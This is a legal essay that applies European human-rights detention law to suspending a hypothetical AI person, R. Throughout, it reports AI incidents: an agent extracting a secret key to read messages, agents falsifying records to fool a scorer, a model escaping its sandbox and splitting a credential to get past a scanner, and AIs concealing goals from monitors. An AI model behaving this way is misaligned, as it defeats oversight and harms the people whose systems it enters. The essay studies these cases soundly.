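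The monitor flagged only 34 tasks, about one in 1,600, at level 3 or above. In one, a user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, and Astra extracted a secret key from a running service and used it to read messages without asking for permission. This is more serious, but it suggests carelessness about permission more than a settled intention to do harm. Level 4 is for behaviour that is part of a broader misaligned plan, which is much closer to what the second criterion requires. The monitor has assigned that level only by mistake or in artificial tests.

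A low rate can still be concerning. At Astra's rate, a system that completed 100 tasks a day would receive a flag at level 3 or above about every sixteen days. How much that matters depends on what the system has access to. A system that reads a colleague's messages every two weeks needs to be repaired, while one that interferes with a hospital's equipment even once a year could justifiably be stopped.

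The regulator should also ask whether the system continues after a clear prohibition. In the Institute's tests, more explicit instructions prevented nearly all of Astra's attacks, so unclear limits probably caused most of them. The two attacks that occurred despite those instructions are more troubling than the other sixty. Concealment is another warning sign, because it makes supervision unreliable. The Hugging Face agents put a lot of work into falsifying their own records, although in the cases the investigators saw, the falsification was meant to fool an automated scorer, not people.

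Taking part in a serious incident does not settle whether an AI meets the criteria. About 95 per cent of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model, which OpenAI deactivated afterwards. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which remained in public use. OpenAI had switched off Sol's filters against hacking for the test, and Wijk and colleagues thought the filters would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions. The same conduct can therefore be a reason to deactivate one system and to restore the safeguards on another.

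R's suspension does not meet the second criterion on the known facts. R's missed evaluations, like Enhorn's missed appointments, are evidence of uncooperativeness but not of danger. The intrusion is more serious, but the regulator would have to find out what R did inside the outside company's system, whether it knew it had no permission, and whether it tried to conceal the intrusion. The regulator would have a much stronger case if R's logs showed a planned and concealed break-in that threatened serious harm.

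### Proving that a stopped system is still dangerous

The third criterion allows confinement only while the disorder persists. Doctors can keep checking this in a psychiatric patient, even in a locked ward. Dutch law in Winterwerp's time required the hospital doctor to record findings about a new patient every day for two weeks, then every week for six months, and then every month. A record like that for R would be blank, because a suspended system does nothing.

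R therefore has no way to escape its suspension and build a record of good conduct while free, as Enhorn did. His conduct during his escapes, including time living quietly on a farm, was central to the finding in his favour in the European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Enhorn v. Sweden* (2005).

A court could draw opposite conclusions from the lack of new conduct. The regulator could argue that R's stored data have not changed, so any fault R had on the first day must still be there. Under that argument, the regulator would meet the third criterion automatically and indefinitely. R's representative could reply that a Swedish court refused to extend Enhorn's isolation in 2001 because it had no information about his behaviour or health. If the court applied that reasoning to R, the regulator could never renew a suspension, however dangerous the system was.

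Neither conclusion is acceptable, and the regulator's argument also misses part of the question. Unchanged data show that R is the same as before, but the first assessment could still have been wrong. Experts may now have better tests, and the outside world may have changed, for example because companies have closed the security gap that R used. Alexander and Simon suggest that at each review the government might have to examine recent alignment technology and show that none of it could correct the system without harming its autonomy. This duty is useful because it gives reviewers something to investigate even when R has done nothing. But they would also need new evidence about R itself, which they could get in three ways.

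The regulator could put a copy of R in a sealed environment and use a method like OpenAI's simulation to recreate the situation just before the intrusion. It could repeat this thousands of times if necessary to see how often the copy breaks in again. OpenAI's simulation was fairly realistic. When another model had to pick the real record from a pair, it chose the simulated one 42.6 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected from random guessing. But R's copy might recognise that it was being tested. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6 per cent of the simulated tasks, compared with 0.76 per cent in the original records, which came from several models.

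Copying also raises a legal objection, because if R is a person, an exact running copy may be one too. Deleting the copy after the test could violate its right to continued existence, and suspending it would leave the regulator with two systems to review. Copying may also be impossible if R depends on its particular machine. The security measures around a suspended system can prevent any test. The Hugging Face investigators could not question the main model because OpenAI had encrypted it and restricted access, and OpenAI said that its own researchers could not use it either.

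A supervised restart avoids the problem of the copy, because the evidence would come from R itself. Winterwerp's hospital did something similar when it let him live outside on a trial basis. According to the European Court of Human Rights, the reasons for his readmissions included filthy lodgings and a broken window, as well as his failure to follow treatment. R could lose its liberty again over something trivial unless a regulator decided in advance which failures justified another suspension.

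The stronger objection is that R would know it was being watched, so good behaviour over a few weeks might be due to the supervision. A rare but dangerous act also might not occur in that time. The supervisors would have to respond in person, because in the Institute's simulations Astra often asked for permission before certain actions but sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated messages. Despite these weaknesses, a restart would provide the evidence closest to what helped Enhorn, and it would give R a chance to build a record of its own.

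Re-examining R's stored weights would be the safest method, since nobody would have to run anything, and it would avoid creating a second person. But interpretability researchers cannot yet predict conduct from internal structure reliably enough to decide someone's liberty. Repeating the same examination would be pointless, because the weights would not have changed. The Court's rule that medical reports must be recent would therefore work differently for R. An old description of its weights could still be accurate, but the methods behind it might be out of date, so reviews should take place when the methods improve as well as at regular intervals.

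The regulator did none of this before either renewal. Because the authorities bear the burden of proof, R would not have to show that it had become safe. The regulator also could not rely on the lack of new incidents as proof that the suspension was working, because any suspended system would have none, whether it was dangerous or harmless. Both renewals therefore fail the third criterion. A court could give the regulator a short time to arrange a proper examination, but 360 days without one is far too long.

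## Would suspension be the last resort?

R's suspension fails all three Winterwerp criteria, but the regulator could try treating R as Sweden treated Eie Enhorn. It would then not have to prove a disorder, but under the Enhorn criteria it would have to show that whatever R might spread endangers the public and that suspension is the last resort for preventing its spread. The last-resort rule also matters for other grounds of detention, because the Court applies it to sub-paragraph (e) in general, and a state that wrote a new ground for AI persons would have little reason to omit it.

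### How much danger is enough

In Enhorn's case, a statute had already settled the first criterion. As the European Court of Human Rights recounted, Sweden's Infectious Diseases Act classed some infectious diseases, including HIV, as "dangerous to society". A state could draw up a similar list of dangerous acts by AI, which might include spreading self-copying malicious code and breaking into the systems of hospitals or power companies. Whether R's break-in belonged on the list would depend on what R did inside the other company's system.

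A list is less helpful for the harm that people fear most from AI, a catastrophe that no system has yet caused. The first criterion does not require the harm to be probable, since HIV counted as dangerous whether or not Enhorn was likely to infect anyone. States also have a duty to protect people's lives, so they cannot simply wait for the first victims. Alexander and Simon cite *Osman v. the United Kingdom* (1998) for the point that a state may be responsible if it fails to protect people from killers who do not work for it, and they think this would probably apply to killings by AI too.

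The size of a possible harm cannot be enough by itself to meet the first criterion. A one-in-a-million chance of killing 100 million people has an expected toll of 100 deaths. Anyone could assign such a chance to almost any advanced system, and nobody could prove the figure wrong. If size were enough, almost every capable AI person would meet the criterion, and the state would have a general power to detain people for being dangerous, which the Court refused Italy in *Guzzardi*.

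The European Court of Human Rights' decisions on criminal suspects suggest a better standard. According to its guide to Article 5, a state may hold a suspect to prevent further offences only if the danger is plausible, considering the person's history and personality, and the authorities' reasons may not be "abstract, general or stereotyped". By analogy, a regulator would have to explain how this particular system could cause the catastrophe, and support the explanation with something the system had done or shown it could do. A low probability might be enough if the harm was enormous, but the estimate would have to rest on facts about the system. Uncertainty about the danger would also be a better reason for a short suspension than for a long one, because experts could use the time to investigate.

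R has shown that it can enter a system without permission. Suppose this is dangerous enough, as both sides in Enhorn's case accepted that HIV was.

### Where the comparison with infection holds

Isolating a carrier makes sense because one infection can lead to many others. The same is true of a system that copies itself to other machines, since every copy has the same fault and can make further copies. Ideas can also spread between systems. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) gives a harmless example. An internal model was working on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. It had been told to post its results only on Slack, a workplace messaging service, but the contest's rules asked for submissions on GitHub, a public code-sharing site. After an hour, the model found a hole in its sandbox, the closed environment meant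 to contain it, and posted its method on GitHub.

OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other contestants had already seen it. Six later record-breaking entries cited the method, including one by Anthropic's Opus 4.7. Suspending OpenAI's model at that point would not have stopped others from using the method, just as isolating one carrier achieves little once an epidemic has begun. If the method had been harmful, acting would have been effective only before the model posted it.

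The comparison with infection fails when the danger lies only in what a system chooses to do. Enhorn had a virus that his conduct might have spread. R carries no malicious code and, as far as anyone knows, has not copied itself, so the danger lies only in its conduct. If the regulator called R's tendency to break into systems an infection, it would be using a medical term for detaining R because it is dangerous.

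An AI's ability to choose does not rule out the comparison altogether, because people with HIV make choices too. Judge Costa would have limited isolation to unintentional spread, and he mentioned a French court that had just sentenced someone to six years in prison for deliberately infecting partners. By his reasoning, which the Court did not adopt, a state could isolate an AI that unknowingly passed on malicious code, but should prosecute one that spread it on purpose. Choice also matters for the second criterion, because an AI, unlike a virus, can follow an instruction or look for a way around it.

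### Measures milder than suspension

Sweden could not name a milder measure that it had considered after the first isolation order, although the last-resort rule does not require the authorities to try every one. Swedish law provided for many such measures. A doctor's instructions could cover isolation at home, employment, school attendance and a patient's general way of life, and the county medical officer could change them at any time. Before using coercion, the officer also had to seek voluntary compliance if this was possible without a risk of infection.

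A law for AI persons could provide a similar range. The following measures run roughly from mild to severe.

| Measure | What it could mean for R | What the regulator would have to record before rejecting it |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated instructions | An explicit ban on entering outside systems, and a new timetable for evaluations | R understood a clear instruction and broke it in a way that endangered others |
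| Monitoring | A monitor that follows R's work and can interrupt it | R evaded the monitor, or could do serious harm before anyone reacted |
| Loss of network access or tools | No connection to outside systems, or only to approved ones | R could get around the block, or could do the harm without a network |
| Restriction to certain tasks | Only work that requires no access to sensitive systems | The permitted work would still give R an opportunity to do the harm |
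| Supervised operation | A person approves every action with outside effects | Supervisors could not understand R's proposals well enough to judge them, or R had deceived them |

R's regulator used little of this range. It gave R three instructions, and R is known to have broken only the one to attend evaluations. The break-in happened before R received any of them. Clearer instructions might have been enough, since they prevented nearly all of the attacks in the UK AI Security Institute's simulations of GPT-6 Astra. The most obvious measure the regulator left out was disconnecting R from the network. R needed a connection to break into another company's system, and because it runs on a single machine, somebody could have unplugged it from the network in a minute.

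A complete disconnection might itself be a deprivation of liberty, because R could think but reach nobody. This exposes a gap in the Enhorn criteria, which require *detention* to be the last resort. If running R in isolation and suspending it both count as detention, a regulator could choose the harsher form and argue that it had only changed the conditions of detention, as in *Munjaz v. the United Kingdom* (2012). A law for AI persons should therefore require suspension itself to be the last resort. Alexander and Simon lend some support to this when they suggest that a quarantined AI might continue to experience a virtual reality of its choice, if its hardware allows this and the risk of escape is low.

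### A model that OpenAI paused and brought back

The model that posted its method on GitHub had been built to work by itself for very long periods. It had already disproved a mathematical conjecture, and some OpenAI staff were using it under monitoring. In another incident, it tried to obtain private solutions that other systems had submitted to a problem. A scanner blocked the attempt because it detected an access credential in the model's code. The model then split the credential into two disguised fragments and reassembled them only when the code ran. It described this as a way around the scanner, both to the user and in its written reasoning.

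OpenAI paused all internal access to the model and then made four changes:

- It turned the incidents into new tests.
- It trained the model to remember instructions better during long tasks.
- It built a monitor that examines the whole course of a task, since each step may look acceptable by itself. The monitor can pause the work and alert the user, who decides whether to continue.
- It gave users a better view of what the model had done and when the monitor had intervened.

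OpenAI then replayed a few situations where the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misconduct, and the company judged what they missed to be low severity. In one missed case, the model explored other live machines without a good reason and tried to enter some that belonged to other employees. In another, it issued a command that would have stopped every process it had permission to stop, but the command timed out. OpenAI restored limited access, and several weeks later it reported no serious circumvention of the safeguards.

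Nobody claimed in this case that the model had a right to liberty, and OpenAI could have left it switched off for good. But the episode shows that a developer can respond to a break-out with something between full access and a permanent stop. OpenAI used the pause to build a new, milder measure. So a regulator should not reject monitoring because one monitor has failed, and should ask whether a suspension could last just long enough to develop a better one.

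The evidence is limited because OpenAI judged its own safeguards, the replays did not reproduce the original situations exactly, and the attack on Hugging Face by other OpenAI agents became known in the same month. The user also may not be the right person to decide whether a paused model may continue, because the user wants the work finished. In R's case, someone with no stake in R's output would have to make that decision.

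### Whether painless suspension is easy to justify

Alexander and Simon argue that a suspended system does not suffer and can be restarted, so where a temporary suspension can prevent extreme harm to people, "proportionality analysis will naturally license that suspension". Their argument is persuasive when the alternative is deletion, because a court would almost always pause an AI person rather than destroy it.

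The Enhorn criteria instead require the authorities to compare suspension with every milder measure, such as disconnecting R or having someone approve its actions. Whether one of those measures would protect the public does not depend on whether suspension hurts. Litwa was held in the sobering-up centre for only hours, but Poland still lost because its authorities had not made such a comparison.

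Painlessness does matter to fair balance, the separate weighing of liberty against the public interest. If nothing milder would work, a suspension that R does not feel is easier to defend than years in a locked ward. But R would still have losses to weigh against the public interest, and suspending it might also harm people who depend on it.

### When supervisors are too slow

The regulator could answer that suspension is the mildest measure that works. Most milder measures depend on someone noticing a problem and reacting in time, but an AI may do its damage in seconds. A supervisor might also approve a series of steps that each look harmless and understand the plan only after the last one. The regulator could therefore compare trying monitoring first to a health authority waiting to see whether a patient infects anyone.

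This reply fits the Enhorn criteria well, because a measure that comes too late is insufficient. It would justify immediately stopping a system that was already attacking a hospital or had repeatedly broken out of its restrictions. But it applies less to milder measures that work in advance, such as removing R's network connection or tools, because they don't depend on anyone's reaction time. The regulator would have to explain why such barriers would fail. Software barriers alone may not be enough, since OpenAI's model found a hole in its sandbox within an hour, but an unplugged cable is much harder to get past.

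A system's speed also has little bearing on how long it must remain off. A system may do harm in seconds, while engineers may need weeks to build a reliable barrier. That could justify a suspension of several weeks, provided that somebody was building the barrier, but R's regulator built nothing in 450 days.

### Alexander and Simon's procedure

Alexander and Simon propose a longer procedure that includes the monitoring AI and the mixed review board. AI persons would promise to report any dangerous goals they noticed in themselves. If certain risk indicators appeared, the monitor would automatically trigger a temporary quarantine. A designated agent would then represent the system while the board decided whether to restart it or keep it inactive. Regular reviews would follow, and the agent could challenge the outcome in court.

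Their model is US law, under which courts decide how much procedure someone is owed by weighing the private interest, the risk of a mistake and the government's interest (*Mathews v. Eldridge*, 1976). Under that test, R might get fewer safeguards if its suspension were painless. Article 5(4) is less flexible, because it gives a detained person the same right to a court with the power to order release even when the detention is comfortable.

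Automatic quarantine could satisfy a law based on Article 5 if it was short. Sweden's medical officers could also isolate someone at once when waiting for a court would be dangerous, but they had to send the order to the court immediately. Alexander and Simon set no deadline for the board's hearing, but the guide of the European Court of Human Rights suggests how soon it should be. When an official rather than a court orders detention, judicial review must come almost as quickly as for a criminal suspect, and in *Shcherbina v. Russia* (2014) a delay of sixteen days was too long. R's regulator is not a court, so 90 days without court review would be far too long.

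An AI that had promised to report any dangerous goal it noticed in itself would have a reason to conceal one if an honest report led automatically to quarantine. Starting with a milder measure, such as supervised operation, would give the AI less reason to hide the goal and would fit the last-resort rule better.

**Expertise.** An alarm from the monitor could justify an urgent stop, but a longer suspension would require experts to check the alarm. Alexander and Simon expect the use of predictions to be the most controversial part of their scheme. They point to American precedents, including software that scores the risk of reoffending, a Chicago programme that predicted who would be involved in violent crime, no-fly lists, and laws that allow further confinement of sexually violent offenders. These precedents are of little help under Article 5. A no-fly list does not detain anyone, and *Ilnseher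 v. Germany* (2018) allowed a man's confinement after his sentence only because he had a mental disorder. A risk score could be a reason to examine R, but should not be enough to suspend R for months.

The board would also have to know what triggered the alarm. Alexander and Simon want a transparent procedure, but an AI that knew every indicator might learn to avoid them. In terrorism cases the Court allows judges to hear some evidence in secret, as long as detainees learn enough about the allegations to contest them. The board could handle an AI's case the same way.

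The board could count as a court even without professional judges, but it would have to be independent of the government and the parties. Alexander and Simon suggest that a specialised government agency might run the entire process, which would compromise that independence if the agency controlled the board. Including AI persons on the board could help it understand the system whose case it is hearing, but the Hugging Face agents' readiness to help their peers is a reason to check for bias. The right to go to an ordinary court could remedy these defects if that court could order the system restarted.

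Every AI person could choose an agent in advance, and the review committee would appoint one for any system that had not. Representation alone is sometimes enough. In *Bah v. the Netherlands* (2021), the pandemic prevented a migrant from attending a hearing, even by video, and the Court accepted that his lawyer had spoken for him. But *Derungs v. Switzerland* (2016) requires an oral hearing, in proceedings with lawyers and witnesses, when judges must examine a detainee's personality to decide how dangerous he is. R's case raises the same question, so R should be able to answer the board at least once, in the secure virtual space that Alexander and Simon mention as a possibility. Someone other than the committee deciding the case should appoint R's agent.

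R would also need to speak to its agent in private. In *Demirtaş and Yüksekdağ Şenoğlu v. Türkiye* (2023), the Court found that the applicants had lacked effective legal help because the prison authorities monitored their meetings with their lawyers and seized documents. A regulator that had ordered R to keep its logs on could read all of R's conversations with its agent unless the law excluded them.

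Regular reviews with the burden of proof on the government fit the European cases well, particularly *Hutchison Reid*. But the agent, not just the authorities, must be able to request a review. A fixed wait of 180 days between renewals would be too rigid if, for example, engineers found a way in the second week to run R safely.

### R's 450 days

A court that applied the Enhorn criteria to R would probably find the whole suspension unlawful. The regulator's case is strongest for the first 90 days, because it had already tried instructions for about two months, much as Sweden had before Enhorn's first isolation. But R had only missed evaluations, and the regulator had not considered disconnecting or supervising R instead. An emergency stop immediately after the break-in might have been lawful for a few days, but by the time the regulator acted, it had had weeks to consider alternatives.

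The renewals are harder to defend. The developer's report might help show that R is dangerous, but the regulator did not use it to explain why milder measures would not work. By the second renewal, the regulator had had 270 days to find out whether they would. The court could order a restart without network access, which would end the suspension while giving the regulator time to arrange supervision.

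Changing one fact at a time shows what these results depend on.

| Facts | First 90 days | First renewal | Second renewal |
|---|---|---|---|
| As given | Unlawful | Unlawful | Unlawful |
| R was actively copying itself | Lawful as a short emergency measure; longer only if disconnection would not be enough | Unlawful | Unlawful |
| R refused all monitoring | Unlawful if the regulator could disconnect R | Unlawful | Unlawful |
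| An independent report before the first renewal supported suspension | Unlawful | Lawful | Unlawful without a new assessment |

If R had been copying itself to other machines, the comparison with infection would be much closer, and the regulator could stop R immediately without first trying milder measures. But within days it would have to ask whether disconnecting R would stop the copying just as well. Suspending R would not stop the copies already on other machines. If those copies were persons too, the authorities would have to assess each one, although evidence of a shared fault could be used against all of them.

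R's refusal of all monitoring would strengthen the regulator's case but would not decide it. Restricted tasks and supervised operation also require someone to see what R is doing, but disconnection would remain available because it requires no monitoring. Enhorn also refused to cooperate with the hospital, and Sweden still lost. An expert could assess R from its existing logs, as psychiatrists use existing records when a patient refuses an examination. The regulator would have to offer monitoring again at each renewal, because R could not reconsider its refusal while suspended.

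An independent report would make the most difference, if it did more than confirm that R had a fault. If outside experts found a high risk of further serious break-ins, tested the milder measures, including disconnection, and explained why each would fail, the first renewal would probably be lawful. The report could not justify the first 90 days, because the regulator did not have that evidence when it ordered the suspension. In *Selahattin Demirtaş v. Turkey (no. 2)* (2020), which concerned suspected terrorism, the Court likewise held that evidence gathered later does not make up for the lack of a sufficient factual basis at the start. The regulator also could not rely on the same report alone for the second renewal, because someone might have built a better monitor, even if R's stored data had not changed in the 180 days since.
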